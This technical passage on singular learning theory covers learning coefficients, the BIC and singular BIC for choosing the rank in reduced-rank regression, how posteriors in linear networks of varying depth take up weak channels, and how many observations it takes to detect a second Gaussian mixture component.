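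For H = 3 and r = 2, M + H = 6 is less than N + r = 7, so the first case applies and λ = (9 − 6 + 10)/2 = 13/2. For H = 3 and r = 0, none of the three inequalities holds and the sum M + H + N + r = 11 is odd, so λ = (48 − 4 − 9 + 1)/8 = 9/2 with multiplicity two. All other entries have multiplicity one and also match the formula.

The dimension count gives the correct λ only on the diagonal, where the model's rank equals the true rank. Everywhere else λ is smaller than the dimension count, and the gap grows with the number of redundant ranks.

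In the bottom row, the rank limit of three does not restrict a 5 × 3 matrix, so the model contains exactly the same distributions as ordinary regression with fifteen free coefficients. Ordinary regression has λ = 15/2 for every true matrix, but the factorised version has λ = 9/2 when the true matrix is zero. The values differ because a smooth prior on A and B gives a prior on BA that puts a great deal of mass near matrices of low rank. A prior spread evenly over the matrices of rank at most H would make the dimension count correct for every r. Drton and colleagues make a related point about principal components. With two variables and one component, the set of possible covariance matrices is smooth, and the singularity comes from the model's parametrisation.

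A statistician who thinks directly in terms of regression coefficients could reasonably reject the smaller penalties, because they follow from putting a smooth prior on the factors. That prior is the natural choice for a neural network, whose weights are the factors.

### When a second rank becomes visible

Suppose that the true 5 × 3 matrix has singular values 1 and 0.2. Singular values measure the strength of the separate input–output channels that make up a matrix. The best approximation of rank 1 keeps the stronger channel and drops the weaker, so its excess loss is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 per observation. The rank-1 model has λ = 7/2 there and the rank-2 model has λ = 6. With equal prior probabilities for the models, and leaving out constants, the free energies cross where

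n / log n = (6 − 7/2)/0.02 = 125

which gives n ≈ 842. If the weaker singular value is 0.4, the loss gap is four times as large and the crossing falls at n ≈ 158. The rank-0 model, which predicts zero for every output, gives way to rank 1 at about n = 21, although so small a sample stretches a large-sample formula.

Because of sampling noise, individual datasets can switch to rank 2 well before or after the crossing at n = 842. The log-likelihood ratio between the true matrix and its rank-1 approximation has mean 0.02n and standard deviation about 0.2√n. A dataset one standard deviation more favourable to rank 2 than average would switch at around 550 observations, and one that is equally unfavourable would switch at around 1,240. The rank-2 model predicts better on average from about n = 125, well below the crossing.

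For a second singular value of size s, the same rule puts the crossing at s² = 5 log n / n. In general, adding a k-th rank raises λ by (M + N − 2k + 1)/2, so the smallest k-th singular value that n observations can reveal is about

s = √((M + N − 2k + 1) log n / n)

This rule is somewhat too pessimistic, because the neglected constant depends on s. When s is exactly zero, the rank-2 model has λ = 9/2 instead of 6. For a small positive s the coefficient is formally 6, but the prior density near the true matrix is larger by a factor proportional to s⁻³, since the prior on the factors favours nearly rank-1 products. This lowers the free energy of the rank-2 model by 3 log(1/s), or 4.8 when s = 0.2. If the remaining constants cancel, the crossing moves from 842 to about 546, and for s = 0.4 it moves from 158 to about 113. The smallest visible effect then satisfies

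ns² = 2 log n + 3 log(ns²)

| n | Smallest visible s, simple rule | With the dependence on s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.053 |

At n = 1,000, each entry of the estimated matrix has a standard error of about 0.03, so a channel's strength must be roughly five or six standard errors before the posterior adds a rank for it. For a weak effect, the relevant gap is between 9/2 and 7/2, the two models' coefficients when the truth has rank 1, which is why the leading coefficient in the corrected equation is 2 instead of 5.

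The posterior can also skip a rank. By the condition for successive transitions, rank 1 leads at some sample size only if s₁²/7 > s₂²/5. If the second singular value is more than about 0.85 times the first, the simple rule predicts a direct jump from rank 0 to rank 2. But rank 1 loses by only a small margin, and the best rank-1 approximation is poorly determined when the two singular values are nearly equal, so the constant terms that the rule omits could easily make rank 1 lead at some sample sizes.

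### A rank that the truth does not need

Now let the true rank be 2 and compare the rank-2 model with the rank-3 model. Both contain the truth, so they have the same minimum loss and differ only in complexity. The table gives λ = 6 for the rank-2 model and λ = 13/2 for the rank-3 model, so the complexity penalty for the redundant rank is ½ log n. Counting dimensions would give a penalty of (15/2 − 6) log n = 3/2 log n. At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the odds against the redundant rank are about 32 to 1, compared with 32,000 to 1 from the dimension count.

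The evidence against a redundant rank builds up slowly. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes a million observations under the correct coefficient, but only a hundred under the dimension count. Evidence for a rank that the truth needs grows in proportion to n, so more data corrects a rank that is too low faster than one that is too high.

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) measures the BIC's error directly in a simpler singular regression, a linear model with six dimensions and an intrinsic rank r between 1 and 6. The paper tracks the gap between the BIC and the log marginal likelihood as n grows. The theory predicts that this gap has a slope of −(6 − r)/2 against log n. In a representative run, the slopes were −2.50 at rank 1, −1.49 at rank 3 and 0.07 at rank 6. After correction with the true learning coefficient, every slope was between 0.01 and 0.07.

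### Choosing a rank without knowing it

The correct penalty for a model of rank 3 is 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 or 15/2 times log n, depending on the true rank, which is what the statistician wants to find. Drton and Plummer call this a problem of circular reasoning and explain why two obvious remedies fail.

One remedy is to estimate the true matrix and use its learning coefficient λ in the penalty. But λ jumps as the matrix changes, and an estimate from noisy data almost always has the full rank that the model allows. The estimated λ would then be half the model's dimension, as in the BIC, even when the last singular value is only noise. The other remedy is to average the penalty over the posterior of the rank-3 model. That posterior gives probability zero to matrices of rank 2 or less, so the average is again the BIC penalty.

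Their solution, the singular Bayesian information criterion or sBIC, averages over the smaller models as well. For a model of rank H and each possible true rank j ≤ H, define the approximate marginal likelihood

L(H, j) = (maximum likelihood of the rank-H model) × (log n)^(m−1) / n^λ

with λ and m taken from the table for that pair. The score S(H) of the model is the weighted average of L(H, 0), …, L(H, H), where the weight of L(H, j) is the posterior probability that the true rank is j. Those probabilities depend on the marginal likelihoods that the scores are meant to approximate. Drton and Plummer therefore use the scores themselves as weights:

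S(H) = Σ S(j) L(H, j) / Σ S(j), with both sums over j ≤ H

For the smallest model, the equation gives the usual BIC value. Each larger model then gives a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution, so a computer can solve them in order, starting from rank 0. The sBIC is the logarithm of S(H).

This example compares ranks 2 and 3 at n = 1,000, in data where ranks 0 and 1 fit so badly that their weights are negligible. If the third rank raises the maximum log-likelihood by g, the odds of rank 3 against rank 2 are as follows.

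| g | Dimension count (BIC) | Coefficient for true rank 2 | sBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 to 7,100 | 1 to 7.1 | 1 to 7.9 |
| 6 | 1 to 78 | 13 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 12 | 5.1 to 1 | 5,100 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| 20 | 15,300 to 1 | 15 million to 1 | 16,300 to 1 |

When the third rank fits only noise, the average gain is 1.5, and at that gain the sBIC penalty stays close to the one given by the coefficient for a redundant rank. At a gain of 20 the third rank is clearly real, and the sBIC approaches the BIC. In between, the criterion prefers rank 3 whenever the average of L(3, 2) and L(3, 3) exceeds S(2). At this sample size L(3, 2) is a thousand times larger than L(3, 3), so the average is about half of L(3, 2), and the choice depends almost entirely on the smaller penalty.

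The sBIC's greater sensitivity also makes it more likely than the BIC to add a redundant rank. When the true rank is 2, twice the gain in maximised log-likelihood from a third rank approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. At n = 1,000 the sBIC therefore adds a redundant rank in about 4 per cent of datasets, compared with about one in 8,000 for the BIC. The sBIC's rate falls as n grows, to around 0.2 per cent at a million observations.

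Drton and Plummer prove that the probability of selecting the smallest true model tends to one, and that for true models the sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount. They acknowledge that their argument for the averaging equation is heuristic. The consistency theorem also supports the sBIC less than it may seem to, because it holds for any penalties that increase in the right order with the size of the model and of the true model, whether or not they are learning coefficients. The BIC is consistent here too. The bounded difference is the property that ties the sBIC to Bayesian inference.

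### Rank selection in simulation

Drton and Plummer tested the criterion with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5. The true matrix had nonzero singular values of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with random singular vectors. For each sample size they generated 200 datasets, each with a new true matrix, and recorded the rank that each criterion selected.

At n = 300, the sBIC correctly chose rank 5 in the vast majority of cases, while the BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. At n = 1,000, both were correct except that the BIC chose rank 4 twice and the sBIC chose rank 6 twice.

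The crossing rule accounts for these results. With half the dimension as the penalty, the fourth singular value, 0.6, becomes visible when n / log n reaches 18/0.36 = 50, at about n = 282. The fifth becomes visible when n / log n reaches 16/0.16 = 100, at about n = 647. A sample of 300 is just past the first crossing and well short of the second, so the BIC should produce a mixture of ranks 3 and 4. A sample of 1,000 is past both crossings.

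The formula also shows why the sBIC did better at n = 300. If the true rank is 4, the coefficients of the rank-4 and rank-5 models are 42 and 45, so the penalty for the fifth rank is 3 log n, or about 17. Counting dimensions instead gives a penalty of 8 log n, or about 46. Dropping the fifth singular value lowers the expected log-likelihood by ½ × 300 × 0.4² = 24, which is enough to justify the fifth rank under the first penalty but not the second.

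The simulation also included the WBIC, which uses Watanabe's tempered average of nLₙ to estimate the free energy. It needs MCMC but no table of coefficients. The ranks it selected varied more than those of the other two criteria. This is weak evidence against the method, since the prior had a standard deviation of 10 on every matrix entry and the sampler ran for only 10,000 steps after a burn-in of 1,000, while a rank-5 model of this size has 125 parameters. Drton and Plummer say that tuning the prior would improve the WBIC, and conclude only that the sBIC can match the state of the art.

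Drton and Plummer also tested whether the criteria approximate Bayesian probabilities, which selecting the right rank does not show. They used a related problem, choosing the number of hidden factors behind changes in the exchange rates of six currencies against the pound. Earlier MCMC calculations on the 143 observations had given two factors a posterior probability of 0.88 under one prior and 0.98 under another, with the remainder on three factors. The BIC gave two factors too much probability, and the sBIC came closer to the MCMC results. On random subsamples of 25 to 100 observations, the sBIC's Bayes factors for two factors against three also stayed close to those from MCMC. They acknowledge that the comparison depends on the particular priors.

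Drton and colleagues have since extended the method to choosing the number of principal components. They determine λ and m completely for that model. In simulations and on real data, they again find that the BIC keeps too few components and that the sBIC corrects this.

### Later criteria

The sBIC needs a formula for λ, which most singular models lack. Imai proposed estimating λ by simulation instead. For each pair of model rank and true rank, his method generates data from the smaller model, estimates λ from the tempered posterior of the larger one, and puts the estimate into the sBIC equations. In reduced-rank regression, with 200 simulated datasets at each of n = 10, 20 and 50, this version selected ranks about as well as the sBIC with exact coefficients, and both did better than the WBIC. The similarity is unsurprising, since the estimated coefficients were nearly right, but errors of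 up to 0.35 in λ did little harm at these sample sizes.

*Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) proposes the criterion LS = nTₙ + λ log n, in which nTₙ replaces the maximum likelihood term, since the maximum likelihood can be hard to compute when the loss has flat directions. Tₙ is the average of −log p over the observed data, where p is the prediction averaged over the posterior. The paper tests LS on one reduced-rank model with three inputs, four outputs, H = 3 and a true rank of 3. The formula gives λ = 6, and the paper's estimate was 6.33. LS was 224.4, while the WBIC ranged from 212.6 to 210.7 as the inverse temperature rose from 3/log n to 10/log n.

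That experiment gives little guidance on choosing a rank. It doesn't compare ranks, and its 4 × 3 matrix has rank 3, so the model has no redundancy and half the dimension is already the right coefficient. It also didn't test an inverse temperature near 1/log n, where the WBIC is meant to approximate the free energy. LS is still circular, because λ depends on the unknown rank. Liu and Suzuki write the sBIC as the maximised log-likelihood term plus λ log n, without the averaging that deals with this problem.

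Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, use the same Tₙ to estimate λ as (WBIC − nTₙ)/log n. This is an estimator, not a selection criterion, and their experiments use normal distributions and mixtures, not reduced-rank regression. On a two-component Poisson mixture with true λ = 0.75 and 750 observations, its mean was 0.758 and its variance 0.0043, about a quarter of the variance of Imai's estimator from a single dataset. An error of one standard deviation is then 0.066 in λ, or 0.43 in λ log n, which changes the odds between two models by a factor of about 1.5. If the estimator does as well on models with no known formula for λ, it would be accurate enough for most comparisons.

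## Rank inside one linear network

A statistician who chooses a rank compares separate models, each with its own limit on the rank. A neural network has one fixed width, and its parameter space contains solutions of every rank up to that width. Its posterior could in principle move from rank to rank as data accumulate, much as the statistician's choice does. In a linear network, the posterior does move towards higher rank, but without jumping.

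This example has the same three inputs, five outputs and true matrix with singular values 1 and 0.2 as the earlier one, but now uses a single network with three hidden units, one more than needed to represent the true matrix.

### Lower ranks are saddles

The best rank-1 solution uses one hidden unit for the strong channel and leaves the others at zero. Its excess loss is 0.02. Let one idle unit receive the second input direction with weight α and send it to the second output direction with weight β. The excess loss becomes

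½(0.2 − αβ)²

The loss has zero slope at α = β = 0. It falls steadily if the two weights grow together, with α = β = t, and reaches zero at t = 0.45, but it rises if they grow with opposite signs. The rank-1 solution is therefore a saddle, with no barrier on the way down. Other parameters, with α = 0 and β ≠ 0, give the same rank-1 matrix, but there the loss has a downhill slope.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) summarises the known results for linear networks of any depth whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input and output. In these networks, only one input–output matrix minimises the squared error, and the lower-rank solutions form levels of saddle points with higher error.

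Any region drawn around a saddle has its lowest point on the border, so the rank-1 solutions have no local free energy of their own. This problem did not arise in the comparison of separate models, because a model limited to rank 1 has no downhill direction towards rank 2.

### Where a weak channel appears

A rough estimate ignores the difficulty. The network with three hidden units has λ = 11/2 if the truth has rank 1 and λ = 13/2 if it has rank 2. Treating these as the coefficients of two phases, with a loss gap of 0.02, gives

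n / log n = 1/0.02 = 50

or n ≈ 282. This is a heuristic, since it applies the formula to a saddle. The separate rank-1 and rank-2 models crossed at n ≈ 842 by the simple rule, and at about 546 after a correction for the strength of the weak channel. The heuristic gives a smaller number because the step in λ is 1 instead of 5/2.

The same correction changes the answer here much more. Once the network fits the strong channel, two hidden units remain to fit a 4 × 2 matrix, whose true value has a single nonzero singular value s. The prior mass within a distance ε of the zero matrix is proportional to ε⁴, because λ there is 11/2 − 7/2 = 2 and the loss is the square of the distance. Around a rank-1 matrix of strength s, the mass is proportional to ε⁶/s². The exponent comes from λ = 13/2 − 7/2 = 3, and the factor 1/s² makes the two expressions agree when ε is about s. Setting ε = 1/√n gives the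 complexity terms

- 2 log n if the second channel is absent from the truth
- 2 log n + log(ns²) if it is present with strength s

The second channel adds log(ns²) to the free energy, rather than log n, and raises the expected log-likelihood by ½ns². Since ½ns² is larger than log(ns²) for every value of ns², the two terms don't balance at any sample size if we ignore the remaining constant. The log n disappears because the free energy of the wide network already includes the penalty for its spare hidden units, whether or not the truth uses them.

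How clearly a channel shows up in the data depends on √n s, its strength in units of the standard error of one matrix entry. At s = 0.2, the heuristic's 282 observations correspond to 3.4 standard errors, a reasonable threshold for a weak channel to become clear. But the heuristic scales incorrectly with s. At s = 0.02 it gives about 54,500 observations, or 4.7 standard errors, whereas keeping the same multiple of the standard error as at s = 0.2 gives 28,200.

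In a network small enough to integrate exactly, the change is visible in full. Let a single hidden unit connect three inputs to one output, y = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃) + noise, and let the prior on b depend only on its length. If the true coefficient vector has length s and s is small compared with the range of the prior, replacing the empirical loss with the population loss gives, with τ = √n s,

Z ∝ n^(−1/2) × (1/τ) e^(−τ²/2) ∫₀^τ e^(t²/2) dt

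The effective learning coefficient then depends on τ alone.

| τ = √n s | n if s = 0.2 | Effective learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 225 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 900 | 1.53 |
| large | – | 1.50 |

The coefficient starts at 1/2, the value for a true vector of zero, and ends at 3/2, the value for a regular model with three parameters. It passes 1, the midpoint, at τ ≈ 1.3. This crossover spans more than a tenfold range of sample sizes.

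### Truths close to a singularity

The table leaves out sampling noise. Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, include it and study prediction error instead of free energy. For a fixed truth, λ jumps at the singularity. To see what happens near the singularity, they let the truth approach it as the sample size n grows, so that its Kullback–Leibler distance from the simpler model is c/n for a constant c.

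Their model is the same single hidden unit with N input coefficients. The expected excess loss on the next observation is Λ/(2n), where Λ is twice the usual learning coefficient. They prove that Λ settles to a definite function of τ as n grows. It equals 1 at τ = 0 and approaches N for large τ, with

Λ ≈ N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/τ²

The sign of the correction depends on N. *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, a shorter conference paper by Watanabe and Amari, gives the numerical values for N from 2 to 6. With N = 2, the singular model predicts worse than ordinary regression once τ exceeds about 2.8. With N = 3, it predicts worse only for τ between 3.8 and 6.8. With N of 4 or more, it predicts better at every τ. So with two or three coefficients, a truth near the singularity can be harder to learn than one far away, which is why the table above rises past 1.5 before settling.

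Suppose a statistician uses the free energy to choose between the hidden-unit model and the model y = 0. If the truth stays at distance c/n, the statistician chooses y = 0 with probability tending to one, however large c is. Selecting the hidden-unit model requires ns² to grow like log n, while the posterior of the single network responds as soon as ns² is of order one. The wide network therefore begins to use a weak channel before a statistician comparing ranks would add one.

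### When the prior is Gaussian

So far the prior has been nearly flat in the region that matters. A Gaussian prior on the weights adds a penalty on their squares to the negative log posterior. This penalty, called weight decay or L2 regularisation, can turn the saddles into minima. Ladewig and colleagues vary its strength, β, in a loss equal to the mean squared error plus β times the sum of squared weights. As β falls, the best solution gains singular directions one at a time, strongest first.

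For one channel of strength s in a network with one hidden layer, and inputs of unit variance, the loss is

(ab − s)² + β(a² + b²)

For a given product, the penalty is smallest when a and b have equal size, so the best product is s − β if β is below s and zero otherwise. The channel enters continuously at β = s. With two hidden layers, the loss is (abc − s)² + β(a² + b² + c²). Near the origin the quadratic penalty outweighs the product of three weights, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive β. As β falls below (s/2)^(4/3), a second minimum becomes lower than the origin, and the best product jumps from zero to s/2.

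Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved this difference between shallow and deep networks with one output. With one hidden layer, the transition is second-order and occurs where the penalty strength equals the length of the input–output correlation vector E[xy]. With more hidden layers, it is first-order. In their simulations, the transitions occurred at about 0.45 and 0.15, respectively. The formula for two hidden layers gives 0.14 when s = 0.45.

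They read the penalised loss as a negative log posterior, so these look like Bayesian phase transitions, but the changes are in the mode, the single most probable parameter. In a singular model, the mode can be far from most of the posterior mass. With noise of variance one and a fixed prior of variance one, β equals 1/n. For s = 0.2, the mode gains the channel at n = 5 with one hidden layer and jumps at n ≈ 22 with two, but the crossover in the table above has hardly begun at n = 5.

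The jump at n ≈ 22 doesn't separate two phases either, because the posterior covers both minima and the region between them. The barrier between the minima, measured in log posterior density, is only about 0.03, far below the value of one at which separate regions begin to form.

Ziyin and Ueda obtain a sharp transition by taking a different limit, in which the temperature and the prior variance go to zero together at a fixed ratio. This corresponds to a prior whose variance shrinks like 1/n, so its influence does not fade as the sample grows. With β held at its critical value, the barrier in the example passes one at n ≈ 740 and keeps growing. Ziyin and Ueda connect the transition to posterior collapse, a failure in which the learned posterior is the same as the prior. That explanation depends on a prior that strengthens with the sample size. With a fixed prior, more data always moves the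 mode away from zero.

### What depth does to redundant rank

The simplest deep linear network is a chain of K scalar weights, y = w₁w₂⋯w_K x + noise. When the true product is zero, the excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂²⋯w_K². Under a flat prior, each weight contributes the ratio 1/2, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for every K. Because all K weights tie, the multiplicity is K. Depth therefore enters Watanabe's formula only through the term −(K − 1) log log n.

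At realistic sample sizes, the log log n term overstates how much each additional weight lowers the free energy. With each weight uniform between −1 and 1 and an excess loss equal to the squared product of the weights, the exact free energies at n = 1,000 are 3.57, 2.08, 1.23, 0.70 and 0.39 for chains of one to five weights. The log log n term alone would give a reduction of 1.93 per additional weight, but the actual reductions are 1.49, 0.86, 0.52 and 0.32 because the bounded remainder also depends on K.

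For matrices, Miki Aoyagi of Nihon University derived the coefficient for deep linear networks in 2024, and Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates it and adds bias terms. Without biases, the calculation starts by subtracting the true rank r from the width of every layer, including the input and output. Then it selects the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers such that the sum S of their reduced widths is at least ℓ times each selected width and less than ℓ times every other width. If M and N are the numbers of inputs and outputs,

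λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ (sum of the squared selected widths) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

where a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, or ℓ itself if the division is exact. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. If some reduced width is zero, only the first term remains and the multiplicity is one.

Take the 3–3–5 network and insert a second hidden layer of three units, making it 3–3–3–5. For a true matrix of zero, the formula selects the three layers of width 3, since 9 is at least 2 × 3 but less than 2 × 5. With S = 9, ℓ = 2 and a = 1,

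λ = 81/8 − 27/4 + 1/8 = 7/2

with multiplicity two. The other true ranks work the same way.

| Hidden layers of width 3 | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |
| Two | 7/2 | 5 | 13/2 | 15/2 |
| Three or more | 3 | 5 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

Counting directions explains the first column. In the shallow network, a 5 × 3 matrix times a 3 × 3 matrix must be zero, which fixes at least nine directions. In the deeper one, the 5 × 3 matrix can stay free while the two 3 × 3 matrices cancel each other, and that fixes only seven. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, show that this count is always exact: λ is half the number of directions in which the solution set is constrained, not merely at most half. (Their restatement of the multiplicity leaves out the final + 1 and gives zero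 in some cases, which is impossible.)

Adding depth thus lowers λ only when there is a lot of redundant rank. For a true matrix of zero, the second hidden layer lowers the free energy by log n, which at n = 1,000 multiplies the marginal likelihood by about a thousand, ignoring constants. For a true rank of 2, λ doesn't change. The reduced widths are then 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the problem behaves like the scalar chain, with a multiplicity that rises from one to two to three as hidden layers are added.

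Going from a true rank of 1 to 2 raises λ by 1 in the shallow network and by 3/2 in the deeper ones. The larger step would move the heuristic's crossover from 282 observations to about 460. The scaling argument again replaces log n with log(ns²), so depth delays the crossover by a constant factor, but it still happens at a fixed number of standard errors.

Adding layers also lowers λ only up to a point, even though the number of weights keeps growing. When every layer has width d and the true matrix is zero, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula gives λ = 3d²/8 for one hidden layer with d even. λ stops falling at d(d + 1)/4 once there are more than d weight matrices. For d = 100, those values are 3,750 and 2,525, compared with 5,000 for ordinary regression.

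### Measured coefficients

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured how the local learning coefficient λ grows with rank. The network had 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one hidden layer of r units, for 20 values of r between 1 and 100. For each r, he generated 500 observations that the network could fit exactly, trained the network, and estimated λ around the trained weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an MCMC method that adds noise to gradient steps. He repeated this ten times for each rank.

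The theory predicts half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices, which is 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.342r − 0.429r², which Lakkapragada describes as a clean match. It has the predicted shape, a quadratic that flattens as r approaches 100, but its values are 11 to 13 per cent below the prediction throughout, for example 3,295 instead of 3,750 at r = 50.

If the shortfall is uniform, it matters little for locating transitions, because it lowers the n / log n of each one by the same 12 per cent or so. It would matter for detecting redundancy, which this experiment didn't test because the data were built to need the rank that the network had. A network with 100 hidden units has λ = 5,000 if the true rank is 100 and about 4,690 if it is 50, a difference of 6 per cent, which is half the measured error.

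Another of his experiments suggests that the sampler is responsible rather than the theory. He estimated λ for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, again from 500 observations, and found values below half the degree. But two different polynomials can't agree on an interval, so the model is regular and its λ is half the number of coefficients. He attributes the low estimates to the restricted range of inputs, which he thinks lets different coefficients give the same function. They more likely come from directions in which the loss rises so slowly that 500 observations and a short chain can't distinguish them from flat ones.

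*From Global to Local* (2025) proves that the usual global convergence guarantees for SGLD do not cover deep linear networks, whose loss with K layers is a polynomial of degree 2K in the weights. Furman and Lau's estimates for much larger linear networks still recovered the theoretical values, so the method can work without a guarantee. Lakkapragada used 2,000 steps with one step size and one strength for the term that holds the chain near the trained weights. Varying these settings would show how much of the 12 per cent they account for.

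## One Gaussian component or two

A mixture model describes data from several groups when nobody has recorded which observation belongs to which group. The smallest example mixes two Gaussians of variance one,

p(x) = α N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α) N(μ₂, 1)

and has three free parameters: the weight α and the two means. The rival model is a single Gaussian of variance one with an unknown mean. As with ranks in regression, a statistician compares two separate models, and the larger one contains the smaller.

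### Two ways for a component to be redundant

Suppose the data come from N(0, 1). The mixture reproduces this distribution when both means are zero, whatever the value of α. It also does so when α = 0 and μ₂ = 0, which leaves μ₁ free because the first component has no weight. Likewise, α = 1 and μ₁ = 0 leaves μ₂ free. The best parameters therefore form three connected lines in a three-dimensional space.

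To find λ, write m for the mean of the mixture and δ for the difference μ₁ − μ₂. The mixture has variance 1 + α(1 − α)δ². Near the line where the means coincide, the excess loss is approximately

½m² + ¼α²(1 − α)²δ⁴

The first term is the loss from a wrong mean and the second is the loss from a wrong variance. For a fixed α strictly between 0 and 1, the marginal likelihood integral is the product of an integral over m, proportional to n^(−1/2), and one over δ, proportional to n^(−1/4). The product scales as n^(−3/4), so λ = 3/4. Integrating over α contributes a finite constant, so there is no logarithmic factor and the multiplicity is one.

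On the other two lines, away from the points where the lines meet, the loss rises quadratically in the weight and in one mean, so the local coefficient is 1. With a uniform prior on the weight, most of the posterior in large samples therefore lies where the two means nearly coincide.

The three-parameter network whose loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ has the same singularity, with α as a, μ₁ as b and roughly μ₂ as c, and its coefficient is also 3/4. Aoyagi derived a formula for the coefficient of one-dimensional mixtures with any number of components, and it gives 3/4 here too. Watanabe's theorem does not apply directly, because the mixture model fails his analyticity condition, but Drton and Plummer note that suitable bounds on the log-likelihood ratio extend it to this case.

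If the data come from two distinct components, exactly two parameter settings are optimal, and they differ only in the order of the components. The loss is bowl-shaped around each, so λ = 3/2, half the number of parameters.

### Measuring the coefficient

Drton and Plummer tested both values by simulation and got slopes of −2.98 and −1.62 against log n. The two-component data had weight 0.4 at a mean of −2 and weight 0.6 at a mean of 2. The prior was uniform on α and N(0, 16) on each mean. They generated 200 datasets at each of six sample sizes and used 10⁷ draws from the prior for each marginal likelihood.

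This brute-force method works only for small samples. At n = 100, about three in ten thousand prior draws have appreciable likelihood on two-component data, which leaves a few thousand useful draws. At n = 1,000, only about a hundred would remain.

The slopes are also less precise than they look. For two-component data, twice the log marginal likelihood ratio varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about √6. This gives the fitted slope a standard error of about 0.3, so −2.98 is closer to the theoretical −3 than we would usually expect. For one-component data the standard error is at least 0.17, so −1.62 is consistent with the theoretical −1.5.

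Imai independently estimated the coefficient of the same mixture. He simulated 1,000 standard normal datasets at each sample size and used a uniform prior on α and N(0, 4) priors on the means. The table shows average estimates from the variance estimator, which he also applied to reduced-rank regression, and from an older estimator by Watanabe that compares two temperatures.

| n | Variance estimator | Two-temperature estimator |
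|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 0.853 |
| 200 | 0.807 | 0.824 |
| 500 | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| 1,000 | 0.764 | 0.777 |

Both approach 3/4 from above. Half the slope in the brute-force simulation is 0.81, close to Imai's values at similar sample sizes, although the priors differ. An estimate from a single dataset is much rougher, because the variance estimator has a standard deviation of about 0.14 at every sample size. At n = 1,000, an error of that size in λ changes the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 2.6.

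### When the second component wins

Let the truth be an equal mixture of N(−μ, 1) and N(μ, 1). The best single Gaussian of variance one has mean zero, and its excess loss per observation is

E[log cosh(μX)] − μ²/2

where X comes from the true mixture. For small μ this is about μ⁴/4. The single Gaussian has λ = 1/2 and the mixture has λ = 3/2, so without constants the free energies cross where n / log n equals one divided by the loss.

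| μ | Excess loss of one Gaussian | μ⁴/4 | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00094 | 0.00098 | 9,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.0136 | 0.0156 | 450 |
| 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 71 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 18 |

The large-sample formula is not reliable for the last row. The other rows need the same kind of correction as a weak channel in reduced-rank regression, because a smooth prior puts extra mass on mixtures that are almost a single Gaussian.

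With Drton and Plummer's priors and the population loss, integrating numerically over the parameters gives even odds at about n = 125 for μ = 0.5 and about n = 2,900 for μ = 0.25. These sample sizes are between a quarter and a third of the values in the table. At n = 450 and μ = 0.5, the odds already favor the mixture by almost 30 to 1.

The coefficient 3/2 assumes that the data determine all three parameters. But two close components first show up as extra variance, and at that stage the weight α is still almost undetermined. The relevant coefficient is then close to 3/4, and the gap to the single Gaussian is 1/4 instead of 1. For very small μ, the same integral puts even odds at

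nμ⁴ = log n + log(nμ⁴) − 0.4

whereas the simple rule gives nμ⁴ = 4 log n. For μ = 0.1, these formulas give about 141,000 and 527,000 observations.

The corrected figures depend on the prior. Since the mixture has one more mean than the single Gaussian, making the prior on the means ten times wider reduces the odds in favor of the mixture by a factor of ten. For μ = 0.5, this raises the sample size at which the odds are even from 125 to around 360.

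They also describe a typical dataset. The mixture's variance exceeds one by μ², and the sample variance has a standard error of about √(2/n), so at n = 125 and μ = 0.5 the excess is about two standard errors. A dataset whose variance is one standard error above average would reach even odds before n = 50, and one whose variance is one standard error below average would reach them only near n = 300.

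### Why close components need so much data

The single Gaussian can match the mean of the mixture exactly, so the first mismatch is in the variance, which differs by μ². The loss is quadratic in a small mismatch, so it is proportional to μ⁴. Halving the distance between the components makes the loss 16 times smaller and raises the critical sample size by a factor of about 22 once the logarithm in the rule is included.

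No other method avoids the fourth-power growth in sample size. *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation of One-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound for any test of one component against two when the variance is known. The bound is on the sum of the worst-case rates of two errors, finding a second component that is absent and missing one that is present. If D is the excess loss of the best single Gaussian, this sum is at least 1 − √(nD/2). Bringing it below one half takes at least 37 observations for μ = 0.5 and at least about 530 for μ = 0.25. The Bayesian comparison reaches even odds at three to six times these sample sizes.

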